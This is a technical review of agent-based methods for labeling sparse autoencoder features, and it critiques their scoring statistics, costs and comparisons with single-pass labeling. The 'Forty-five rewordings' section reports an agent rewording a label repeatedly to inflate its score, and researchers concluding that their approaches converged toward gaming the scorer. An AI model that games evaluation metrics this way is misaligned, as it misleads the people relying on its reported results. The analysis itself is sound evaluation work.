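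It may also use fewer texts than the 12 per group given in the main description. One hypothesis in the paper has d = 0.55 and p = 0.182. At that effect size, 12 texts per group would give p ≈ 0.10, while six would give 0.18. An appendix mentions 24 test texts spread over positive, negative, edge and adversarial cases, which would be six of each if they are split evenly.

The fuzzing measure has a more serious problem. In the standard test, as Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* describes it, random highlights serve as the wrong answers, and a good label should lead the judge to reject them. InterpAgent's published formula uses only random highlights and counts each acceptance as a success, so a vague hypothesis that seems to fit any token could score 1 and a precise one could score 0.

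InterpAgent ranks the hypotheses on each measure and then takes the average:

r̄(h) = (1/M) Σₘ rₘ(h)

where M is 7 and rₘ(h) is the position of hypothesis h on measure m. Tied hypotheses share their average position, so four that tie for first place get 2.5 each. Ranking makes it possible to combine measures with different units, but it discards the size of the differences.

InterpAgent also applies a Pareto filter, which removes a hypothesis if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

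### A feature for informal French

The single-pass label for a feature in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B described expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting. It missed the obvious fact that the activating texts were in French. All four revisions describe informal or colloquial French in discussions of technology.

| Measure | Revision 2 | Revision 1 | Revision 4 | Revision 3 | Original label |
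|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Surprisal | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Embedding | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Judge | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| p-value | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.026 | 0.879 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's d | 2.53 | 2.24 | 1.39 | −0.72 | 0.00 |
| **Average rank** | **1.92** | **2.28** | **3.21** | **3.50** | **4.07** |

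Revision 2 ties with three others on detection, comes first on fuzzing, third on surprisal, joint first on embedding, joint second on the judge's rating, joint first on the p-value and first on d. Its average rank is

(2.5 + 1 + 3 + 1.5 + 3 + 1.5 + 1) / 7 = 1.93

which matches the published 1.92 apart from rounding.

The refined hypotheses did badly on several measures. Three of the four scored zero on fuzzing, and the judge gave the winner 4 out of 10 for its fit to the top texts. The original label, which does not mention French, had the best surprisal score. For Revision 3, the texts that should have activated the feature activated it less than the controls did.

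Revision 3's failure is odd because Revision 1 is nearly the same hypothesis. Both describe French colloquial expressions and syntax in informal discussions of technology and troubleshooting, yet Revision 1 has d = 2.24 and Revision 3 has d = −0.72. The most likely explanation is that the LLM happened to write different test texts for them. If so, the order of the revisions depends heavily on luck, and small differences in average rank mean little.

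Revision 2 ranks ahead of Revision 1 only because of the fuzzing measure. Without it, both have an average rank of 2.08. If a low fuzzing score counted as good, as it should when every highlight is random, Revision 1 would have the better average rank, 2.14 to 2.50.

The Pareto filter also, oddly, removes Revisions 3 and 4, which mention French, and keeps the original label, the only one that doesn't. Revisions 3 and 4 drop out because Revision 2 is at least as good on every printed figure. The original label stays because no other label has a better surprisal score.

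Still, adding French to the label was clearly right. The original label has d = 0 and p = 1.00. Equal averages in the two groups would normally give a one-sided p-value of 0.5, so the 1.00 is probably a default value, used because no text activated the feature and the test could not run. For Revisions 1 and 2, the feature's activations on the texts written to match the label were well separated from those on the controls. This separation is much better evidence for adding French than the detection scores, because the gap between 0.89 and 1.00 comes from a single missed text.

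The rest of the label is less certain. All four revisions kept "technology" from the original and describe the French as informal. An informal French text about cooking and a formal French text about software would test the topic and the informality separately. If both activated the feature, "French" might be enough. That label could still be too broad, because a feature in the first layer may respond to only a few common French words.

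### A feature with no agreed label

For one feature in layer 4, the loop didn't settle. The two leading hypotheses were "Coding snippets and equations", from FeatureFinder, and a single-pass label about medical research and methodologies.

| Measure | Code and equations | Medical research |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fuzzing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Surprisal | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Embedding | 1.00 | 1.00 |
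| Judge | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| p-value | <0.001 | 0.064 |
| Cohen's d | 13.07 | 0.99 |
| **Average rank** | **2.29** | **2.57** |

The four revisions ranked third to sixth. The first was about pharmacology and geometry, with an emphasis on compound or hyphenated words. Later ones added Spanish word forms. Each revision was meant to fix the previous one, but the descriptions became longer and stranger, and none ranked above the single-pass label.

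The order of the top two hypotheses, code and medicine, is almost arbitrary. Code ranks higher on the p-value and d, medicine ranks higher on two other measures, and they tie on the remaining three, so they would tie overall if they were the only hypotheses ranked. Code comes first in the full table only because more of the other hypotheses fall between the two on the p-value and d than on the measures where medicine ranks higher. If the p-value and d counted as one measure, medicine would come first.

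InterpAgent flagged the feature as polysemantic, and it may be, but only the code-and-equations hypothesis has strong support from measured activations. The medical-research hypothesis is supported by an LLM's ratings, and activations on medical texts were not clearly higher than on their controls. An agent could test that hypothesis by running medical texts that contain no formulas, code or hyphenated compounds. If the feature stayed inactive on those texts, "medical research" would look like a wrong label, and there would be less reason to give the feature two meanings.

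The embedding scores of 1.00 in this table are probably on a different scale from the published formula. Under that formula, a hypothesis would score 1.00 only if its embedding matched those of all the active texts almost perfectly and had no similarity to those of the inactive texts. Embeddings of ordinary sentences don't produce such extreme similarities.

### How often a revision came first

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared revised labels with single-pass labels across many features. An LLM wrote a label from each feature's top-activating texts, then revised it for up to four rounds. They ranked the original label together with its revisions, and a revision came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

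The first two figures are averages over two layers. GPT-4o mini's average weights the layers equally, although it covers 100 features in one and 1,500 in the other. Pooling all 1,600 features gives about 61%. Claude's figure covers only 60 features.

These percentages should be compared with 80%, not 50%, because the original label is one of five candidates. If all five were equally good and their scores were independent, each would come first 20% of the time, so a revision would win 80% of the time. The breakdown by round shows that the results are close to that.

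| LLM and layer | Features | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
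| *Five equally good labels* | | *20%* | *20%* | *20%* | *20%* | *20%* |

Claude's percentages correspond to 10, 10, 13, 13 and 14 wins. If the five labels were equally good, each would be expected to win 12 times, and chance alone would produce a spread at least this uneven almost nine times out of ten. Both Gemini runs are also compatible with five equally good labels. With GPT-4o mini, the original label won far more often than the expected 20%.

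The chance figure could be lower than 80%, because revisions of one label often resemble each other. If all four revisions were identical and had the same score, a revision would beat the original by luck only 50% of the time. If the revisions' scores had a correlation of 0.5 with one another and none with the original's, the chance figure would be about 71%. With a chance figure near that level, results of 79% or 83% could include a real improvement.

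The French feature shows why the true chance figure is hard to estimate. Its revisions meant nearly the same thing, which lowers the figure. But their scores varied widely, which raises it again by giving the revisions several separate chances to win. The revisions may also resemble the original label, and if all five labels resemble each other equally, the figure returns to 80%.

Comparing only the original with the last revision would avoid most of this, because chance would then be 50%. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando don't report this comparison. In the table, the fourth revision came first less often than the original in four of the five runs, though only barely in one.

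They also suggest that most of the improvement comes in the first one or two rounds. The first two revisions account for 36% to 57% of the wins from all revisions, depending on the run. If all four revisions were equally good, the first two would account for 50%.

According to Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, when the original label stays on top, the usual reason is that the feature is poorly defined or polysemantic. The choice of LLM also matters. In layer 13, the original won for 39% of features with GPT-4o mini and 21% with Gemini, for the same features. Weaker models may write worse revisions, which is also how Marin-Llobet and Ferrando interpret the difference.

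A second bias favors revised hypotheses, because the LLM revises a hypothesis to improve its scores on its weakest measures, and the winner is then chosen using the same measures. A fair final test would need new texts and at least one measure not used in the revisions. For comparison, the agent in *automating interpretability with agents 2* only matched Delphi's single-pass labels.

### The missing control

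The table therefore cannot show that revising a label works better than generating another one. A direct test would rank four revisions together with four single-pass labels from the same LLM. If revision adds nothing, the top-ranked label should be a revision about half the time.

Such a test would still favor InterpAgent on cost. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured costs on 26 features with GPT-4o mini:

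| | Single-pass label | InterpAgent |
|---|---|---|
| LLM calls | 1 | 13 |
| Tokens | 727 | 16,867 |
| Time | 7.4 seconds | 176.3 seconds |
| Cost | $0.0002 | $0.0061 |

One InterpAgent explanation uses as many tokens as 23 single-pass labels. The real number may be higher. One opening label plus three calls in each of four rounds (to write tests, criticize the hypothesis and revise it) already makes 13 calls, so the count seems to leave out the calls that score hypotheses. A strict comparison would include scoring for both methods.

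InterpAgent is cheap in absolute terms, at about $6 for 1,000 features with GPT-4o mini. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project a cost of $0.124 per feature with GPT-5.4. But the same projection gives about $0.002 per feature for GPT-4o mini, a third of the cost they measured, so the true cost with GPT-5.4 might be closer to $0.40.

Generating more labels and keeping the best is a serious alternative to running new experiments. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce used this method to label every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, an LLM wrote many labels from different samples of the top texts, a simulator scored them, and the best one was stored in the database. One neuron's five labels scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The worst described technical information or official documentation, while the best listed word fragments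 such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The LLM found the better label through another attempt at reading the evidence, without a new experiment.

The average best score rose quickly over the first few labels and then more slowly, following a power law. Little of this rise was due to luck in the selection. Choi and colleagues picked the best of 25 labels for each of 100 neurons, and the average score fell by only 0.04 when they scored those labels on new texts. If InterpAgent's 16,867 tokens were used for 23 labels of this kind, the best of them could be much better than the single label InterpAgent has been compared with.

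Extra labels also have a limit. All of Transluce's labels came from top-activating texts, so they could all miss the same boundary. An agent that runs a text about cooking in French learns something it could not learn from the top texts, however many times it read them. Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether this is worth the tokens.

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared methods for improving a model's answers with a control that generated the same number of tokens. The tests used math problems and three small models of up to 7 billion parameters. The control sampled several answers and kept the most common one. No method reliably beat it in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did reliably worse. One of the methods, Self-Refine, has the model criticize and rewrite its own answer. With the largest model, it scored 3.6 percentage points below the control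 on school problems and 6.3 below on competition problems. Some of these methods would have looked helpful if they had been compared with a single answer, the way InterpAgent's revisions are compared with a single label.

In Mirzaei's tests, the model received no feedback on whether its answer was right. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, used programming problems to show that outside feedback can change the result. After each failed attempt, the model received the real error message and tried again, up to five attempts. The control was five independent attempts.

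| Model | Repair with error messages | Five independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

Repair used fewer tokens in every case, and less than half as many for the 70B model. The comparison is imperfect because the independent attempts used more random sampling than the repairs did.

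InterpAgent's activations resemble the error messages because they come from outside the LLM, whereas its critic's opinions and judge's ratings are closer to self-criticism. But activations are less conclusive than error messages, which come from tests that settle whether a program is right. An inactive feature may only mean that the LLM wrote a bad test text. Revision is therefore likely to help most when the LLM is strong and pays attention to the activations. The GPT-4o mini results fit the prediction about the LLM's strength, but only an equal-cost comparison on features could confirm the whole prediction.

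### Neurons in a weight-sparse model

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried InterpAgent without an SAE. They used a small transformer that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code in 2025, with most of its connections forced to zero. Its neurons tend to have simpler roles than those of an ordinary model.

FeatureFinder compared the neurons' activations on 16 kinds of Python syntax, with 100 prompts for each kind. For 14 of these kinds, FeatureExplainer then wrote a hypothesis about the top neuron and tested it on new prompts. The hypotheses predicted activity correctly 75% of the time on average. Accuracy was 100% for the try/except neuron, 94% for both the import and function call neurons, and 69% for the class definition neuron.

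Twelve of the 14 neurons scored above 50%, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando treat as chance. A single neuron could easily score above 50% by luck. The reported accuracies are consistent with tests of 16 prompts (0.938 is 15/16 and 0.688 is 11/16), and random guessing would get at least nine of 16 right about 40% of the time. The average over all 14 neurons is much more reliable. But these neurons had no single-pass labels, so the experiment did not test whether the loop improved on single-pass labeling.

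InterpAgent's results can be checked against human work, because Gao and colleagues had manually identified four neurons in layer 0 that help the model close a string with the right quotation mark. InterpAgent found two of them, one as its top marker for double-quoted strings and the other as a leading marker for single-quoted strings. It missed a third, which responds to both kinds of quote, because FeatureFinder looks for differences between categories and this neuron's response barely differs between the two. The fourth neuron's role was visible in a quantity that InterpAgent did not measure.

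Finding the right neuron is also easier than explaining its role. InterpAgent matched one neuron to double quotes, but the manual analysis describes that neuron as both detecting and classifying quotation marks. The manual analysis also traced how the neurons work together, which InterpAgent did not attempt. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando put the manual work at about one researcher-day and their own pipeline at under two minutes.

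### Finding features and steering one

FeatureFinder chooses features to explain, a task the other agents leave to the user. Given groups of prompts, such as 500 in each of several languages, it records every feature's activations. It then clusters prompts with similar activations and uses a rank-based statistical test to find features that are more active in one group than in the others. An LLM judge then filters these candidates. It kept 18 of 2,453 for Romance languages and six of 3,394 for Semitic languages. These features were clearly more active on their own language family than on random controls, but, as with the supposed reasoning features, a difference between groups of prompts doesn't show what causes it. A "Spanish" feature might respond to the language, to accented letters or to a few common words.

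InterpAgent can also check an explanation by steering on request, but the ranking doesn't use steering by default. One feature in layer 0 had the refined label "Spanish or Hispanic language and cultural cues". Marin-Llobet and Ferrando raised its activation with a steering strength of +50 while Gemma-2-2B completed "Hello, my name is". The completion changed from Michael, a student at the University of Iowa, to Carlos, who was going to study at the University of Costa Rica.

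The same change worked in the version of the model trained to follow instructions. Without steering, it suggested a chicken stir-fry when asked what to cook. With steering, it offered pasta and tacos in a mixture of English and Spanish. Steering also changed its holiday recommendation from Italy to "España".

Carlos is the most informative of these results because the steered sentence is still in English. The label's "cultural cues" would have predicted the change, but a label that mentioned only the Spanish language would not. The examples cover only three prompts and one steering strength, however. A fuller test would steer other Spanish-related features by the same amount, to see whether the cultural shift is specific to this feature. It would also lower the feature's activation while the model writes about Costa Rica in English and then in Spanish, to see which gets worse.

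## An agent that tied with the single-pass tool Delphi

InterpAgent's success was hard to interpret because its revisions had four chances to outrank one label. Parkhamchuk and Payne ran a simpler comparison in the Fall 2025 cohort of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) and described it in a LessWrong post. They built an agent on top of Delphi, then scored one final label per feature from each method. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote and judged the labels for both methods. Across 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi averaged 83.8%.

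Either the agent was too weak to benefit from its experiments, or the scores can't register a better label.

### Nineteen failures in fifty labels

The project began by auditing Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Parkhamchuk and Payne wanted each label to cover most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two short sentences, withstand attempts to refute it, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen labels (38%) failed at least one of these criteria.

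| Failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (too broad or too narrow) | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Missed output role | 7 | A description of the input for a feature that anticipates words about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| Hard to read | 3 | 89 words listing days and times, where a person needed 14 |

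The output failures occur because Delphi shows the LLM the texts that activate a feature but not the tokens that the feature promotes. At each step, an LLM gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a feature can promote some tokens by raising their scores. Texts that activate such a feature may have little in common except what comes next, as with the "say 8" feature that an older method labeled "citation numbers".

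"Sensitivity" here refers to a fault in the label, whereas Tian and colleagues use it to mean how reliably the feature itself activates. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite them as finding poor sensitivity in most interpretable features, but they found it in only about 6%.

The 38% failure rate is based on 50 features, so its 95% interval is roughly 26% to 52%. The rate also depends on the researchers' own criteria, several of which Delphi's standard scores don't measure.

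### Tools for each kind of failure

The agent has tools to address these failures. It can sample texts from the feature's whole activation range, fetch texts that don't activate the feature and write new ones to find the feature's boundaries. It can also list the tokens that the feature promotes and steer the target model to find the feature's output role. The steering tool searches for a suitable strength by measuring how much the next-token probabilities change. The best strengths were around 2 to 3, and higher ones produced gibberish. The agent can request a score for a draft label at any time.

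Parkhamchuk and Payne found the hypothesis tester the most useful tool. It runs four kinds of test, shown here with invented sentences for one of their features, which responds to recorded evidence:

| Test | What the agent writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | A text that should activate the feature | "Police released the video of the robbery" |
| Negative | A text that should leave it inactive | "The band released the video for its new single" |
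| Contrastive pair | Two texts that differ only in the suspected element | "The jury saw the footage of the crash" and "The jury saw the site of the crash" |
| Breaking | A text chosen to prove the hypothesis wrong | "The dashcam had caught everything" |

The music video sentence contains the word "video" but doesn't involve evidence, so it helps test whether the feature responds to the word or the meaning. The dashcam sentence describes recorded evidence without using the word. If the feature stayed inactive on that sentence, "recorded evidence" would be too broad an explanation.

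During long investigations, the agent left useful observations out of the final label, which mostly reflected its latest findings. Parkhamchuk and Payne added one tool that saves an insight and another that retrieves the saved insights before the agent writes its label. These tools consistently improved the labels, but early findings still got lost in long runs, which used 60,000 to 350,000 tokens.

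Labeling each feature with the agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70, so labeling all 16,384 features in this SAE would cost roughly $6,400 to $28,000. Single-pass labels for all of them would cost about $3 at the prices Paulo and colleagues reported, although they used a different LLM.

### Forty-five rewordings

The trace for feature 7 starts well. The agent looked up the feature's basic data, suspected that it was polysemantic, and ran five rounds of tests on four different theories. Then it stopped investigating and reworded its label 45 times in a row, which raised the score by only 2%.

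Picking the best of so many versions could produce a gain of that size by luck, as with NeuronScope's 40 candidates. Some scores also depend on how a label is worded. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased labels without changing their meaning, detection scores stayed fairly stable, but the reliability of fuzzing scores was only 0.24 on one model and 0.27 on the other. An agent that keeps rewording a label can therefore raise its fuzzing score without learning anything about the feature.

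The agent also rarely used steering, because steering results don't raise detection or fuzzing scores, even though output roles were among the most common failures in the audit. DAFI, unlike detection and fuzzing, scores a label's account of the output directly. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's, because those scored well. They concluded that every approach they tried had "converged toward gaming the scoring method". In *Agentic Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Georg Lange, who mentored the SPAR study, describes agents that form hypotheses about features and circuits and test them by intervening in the model.

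### The scores on 27 features

Human interpretability experts also wrote labels, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. The embedding score in the table measures how similar texts are to the label and does not use a judge.

| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
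| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

Averaged over all three scores, the humans got 67.6%, the agent 82% and Delphi 84%. The post's summary gives 58% for the humans, but that is their detection score alone, so it puts them 24 points behind the agent instead of 14.

Calling the result a tie between the agent and Delphi is fair. If the difference between their labels' scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points across features, the standard error over 27 features would be 1.9 points, nearly as large as the 2.2-point gap. Either method could still have a small advantage. Unlike Delphi, the agent could check its score while it worked, which should have helped it.

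Parkhamchuk and Payne also grouped the features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that comes from its most common token. For example, a feature that responds almost only to "so" has a high concentration.

| Token concentration | Features | Human experts | Agent | Delphi | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
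| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

They write that the gap between methods grows as features become more diffuse, but these figures show no such trend. The agent leads by 2.1 points in the top row and trails by 4.1, 2.0 and 2.0 points in the other three. Most of its overall deficit comes from the 12 features in the second row, and it trails by 0.6 points on the other 15.

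### Was the agent too weak?

In several runs, the agent reached a correct explanation partway through and then refined it into a worse one. It also kept refining bad hypotheses when it should have started again. It succeeded in targeted runs on features where Delphi had failed. Delphi labeled one of these features as responding to the preposition "on", while the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns related to television. The agent's labels were usually shorter and easier to read than Delphi's, and when they were wrong, they tended to be too specific.

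Using Haiku for both methods makes the comparison fairer but limits the result to one small explainer. Earlier work reviewed by van der Ben and colleagues found that larger explainers write better descriptions. A larger model might also manage a long investigation better, which would help the agent more than it would help Delphi, which makes a single request.

The strongest evidence against the agent is that a simple script outscored both it and Delphi. The script tried several labeling strategies on each feature and kept the label that scored highest. This is also evidence against a hard ceiling at Delphi's level, since the script scored higher without doing any investigation.

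The "Best" column doesn't establish a ceiling either, although Parkhamchuk and Payne present it as one, because a fourth attempt could beat the best of three. The column appears to average the highest of the three scores for each feature, which comes to 85.5% over all 27 features, only 1.7 points above Delphi.

### Was the scorer at fault?

The "so far" feature is the best evidence against the scorer. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%. The human label, which covered "so" in "so far", "thus" in "thus far" and "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

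The fuller label is probably more accurate. Neuronpedia has a page for what appears to be the same feature, and it lists "date" and "far" as the tokens the feature promotes most strongly, along with "bisher", German for "so far". A feature specific to "so far" would be unlikely to promote "date". This one seems to help the model finish any phrase that means "until now", such as "to date", and Delphi's label omits that output role.

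The human label's low score is also hard to justify under the scorer's own method. In detection, the judge sees whole texts, so any text that contains "so far" fits both labels. A judge that applied both labels correctly could score the human label much lower only if many of the inactive texts contained "thus far" or "to date", which is unlikely in a random sample. If half the texts were active and the judge made no mistakes on the inactive ones, it accepted 95 of every 100 active texts with Delphi's label but only 18 with the human label, and most of the 82 it rejected must have contained "so far".

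Sampling error is not a plausible explanation for the poor result. The individual detection and fuzzing scores in the post are all multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit 200 texts per feature, and sampling error on 200 texts is about 3.5 points at most. Haiku seems to have misapplied the longer label, which would be easy to check by rescoring the same labels with a stronger judge.

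Parkhamchuk and Payne have a more general explanation. The strongest activations often look clean, but more than 98% of activations are weaker and much noisier. People who investigate the whole range add qualifications to their labels, and the judge struggles to apply them. The humans were only 1.6 points behind on the embedding score, which needs no judge. This fits the explanation, but that score mostly reflects whether a label has the right topic, and is a weak test of its boundaries.

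Feature 7 is a harder case for the researchers. The human label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A label that only confused the judge should score about 50%. The judge's detection answers were related to the feature but backwards, since reversing every one would give 69.5%. The researchers report that the label was accurate in manual tests, but people tend to write test prompts where they expect a label to work, and this one may have failed on ordinary text.

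The human labels were also better mainly on criteria that the same researchers set and that the labels were written to meet. MAIA's evaluation is a more independent test, in which readers see only a description and have to pick out what activates the component.

Even the fuzzing scores of the winning methods are hard to interpret, because it is possible to pass the fuzzing test without the label (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*). In a local rebuild of current Delphi's test items, every inactive text has a highlight at the same position, which is highlighted in only 4.3% of active texts. A rule that answers "yes" unless that position is highlighted is right 97.8% of the time, averaged over active and inactive texts. So a fuzzing score of 79% is not, on its own, evidence of a good label. But LLM judges may not use such shortcuts, since one judge's score barely changed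 when Chen removed similar ones from older test items. The shortcuts are also the same for every label, so they don't explain the tie.

The scorer is therefore partly responsible for the result, but this is little evidence that the agent's labels were better than Delphi's. The human results show that a good label can score badly, but not that the agent was writing such labels. Its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Delphi's, which suggests that the two methods wrote similar labels. The study covered only 27 features from one layer, too few to show how often the scores hide a real improvement. A second careful comparison, on circuit components, also found a tie.

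### Features with nothing to label

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest a third limit, the quality of the SAE. An SAE may split one concept between features, or a general feature may stay inactive when a more specific one activates instead. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that doesn't activate on algebra because an "algebra" feature does. No short label would fit such features well. The lower scores for diffuse features only weakly support this explanation, because a coherent finance feature would also spread its activation over many tokens.

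DECODE, a visual tool for finding where automated interpretation went wrong, tests the idea more directly. Kim and colleagues released it in November 2026. Three interpretability researchers each used it for about two hours on the 16,384 features of an SAE on layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each feature they inspected, DECODE showed texts from the whole activation range, labels from three LLMs, and the labels' scores. Each researcher fully diagnosed between 85 and 106 features by hand, and classifiers trained on these judgments classified the rest.

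| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| The labels missed a pattern | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| No coherent pattern in the texts | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Two features split a concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If these figures are right, better labels could help with only 5% to 9% of features, so it is not surprising that an agent tied with Delphi. Arbitrary splitting was rare. In one case, a feature responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature.

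The exact percentages are not very reliable. Kim and colleagues compared the diagnoses with a reference set that one of them had made with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' own judgments had an F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged over the five categories, but the classifiers' extensions of those judgments scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The order of the two main failures is more reliable, because each expert diagnosed more features by hand as having no coherent pattern than as having a missed pattern (16 to 5, 20 to 9 and 25 to 6).

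A baseline that relied only on automatic score thresholds classed 58% of these incoherent features as well explained. Its cut-off for the average score was lenient, at 0.35, when random guessing gives 0.5. Still, this error is the opposite of the one in the "so far" case, where a good label failed.

The "no coherent pattern" category may also cover several different problems. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features and features with output roles might need their own categories. In the SPAR audit, 14% of labels missed an output role. If the rate were similar in this SAE, such features could make up nearly a third of those the experts found incoherent.

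The experts also worked from a fixed set of texts. One wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature activated, which is the kind of experiment agents run.

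## DAFI: testing what activates a feature and what it changes

DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation) has a separate score for a feature's effect on the output, unlike the SPAR agent, whose scores gave it little reason to steer. Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind NeuronScope, released it in September 2026. Their running example is a feature that activates on "cat" and "kitten" and, when steered, makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". A label that describes only the activations ("cats") or only the steering effect ("affectionate words") would not help anyone predict the other.

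### Why activations don't reveal effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Only the two facts together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

More activation data won't necessarily show what a feature changes, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Ordinary prompts show how the output varies with the activations those prompts produce, while steering pushes the activations in a direction the experimenter chooses. If the activations never varied in that direction across the prompts, the data are compatible with any response to steering, large or small, positive or negative.

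In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on activations ranked one feature first for this kind of task, but removing it barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after their main analysis, so it is only an illustration.

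Some features have little useful effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, amplified a feature that activates on "primary". At moderate strength the text stayed ordinary, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". Amplifying a feature for "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. In the two Gemma-2 models they tested, features in the first half of the layers mostly behaved like the "primary" feature, those in the last third mostly behaved like the "hair" feature, and few features behaved like both.

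### Labels based on the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two cheap ways of describing an output effect. VocabProj uses the matrix W_U, with which the model turns its final activations into a score for every possible next token. It computes

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

where v is the feature's direction in the model's activations, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and w lists the resulting token scores. Token Change amplifies the feature on 32 random text fragments and records the average change in each token's score. In both cases, an LLM reads the tokens at the top and bottom of the list and writes a label.

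To test a label, the researchers generated text while steering the feature and while steering each of two random features. A judge model then used the label to pick which of the three sets of texts came from the feature. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For Gemma-2 SAEs on the residual stream, the judge was right 49% of the time with labels from top-activating texts, 55% with Token Change labels and 57% with VocabProj labels. The residual stream is the running total that passes from layer to layer. The best combination of input and output evidence raised the judge's accuracy to about 66%. Labels from top-activating texts were usually better at predicting activations, and combining the evidence improved those predictions too.

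### Coverage and boundary rejection

DAFI uses an LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write three hypotheses about a feature. One is about what input activates the feature, one is about how the feature changes the output, and the third, called the functional hypothesis, is about how the input and output are related. For the cat feature, the functional hypothesis might be that text about cats biases the model toward affectionate language. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also judges the results for scores that require it.

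The input score starts with two sets of prompts. An LLM reads the input hypothesis and writes positive prompts, which should activate the feature, and boundary prompts, which should not. If τ is the activation cut-off, then

- Act (activation coverage) = the share of positive prompts with an activation above τ
- Bnd (boundary rejection) = the share of boundary prompts with an activation of τ or less
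- input score = 2 × Act × Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

Like F1, the input score is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either coverage or rejection is low. Suppose a feature responds only to cats but is labeled "pets", and the test uses ten texts about cats and ten near misses, eight about dogs and rabbits and two about lions. The label covers all ten cat texts but excludes only the two about lions, so coverage is 1.0 and rejection is 0.2. The score is 2 × 1.0 × 0.2 / 1.2 = 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.60.

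A broad label fails that way on a fixed set of texts, such as the close negatives that Ma and colleagues use. But DAFI's prompts come from the label, which can reverse the pattern. For "pets", some positive prompts would be about dogs and rabbits and wouldn't activate the feature, so coverage would fall. The boundary prompts might be about cows and wolves, which wouldn't activate it either, so rejection would be perfect. Under DAFI's formulas, a label that is too narrow covers well and rejects badly. With "Persian cats", for example, every positive prompt would activate the feature, but so would boundary prompts about tabbies.

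### The output and functional scores

For the output score, DAFI amplifies the feature in up to five prompts that activate it. It keeps the 30 tokens whose scores rise most and the 30 whose scores fall most. A judge model then decides which of these tokens fit the output hypothesis:

output score = (total rise of promoted tokens that fit − total fall of suppressed tokens that fit) / total rise of all promoted tokens

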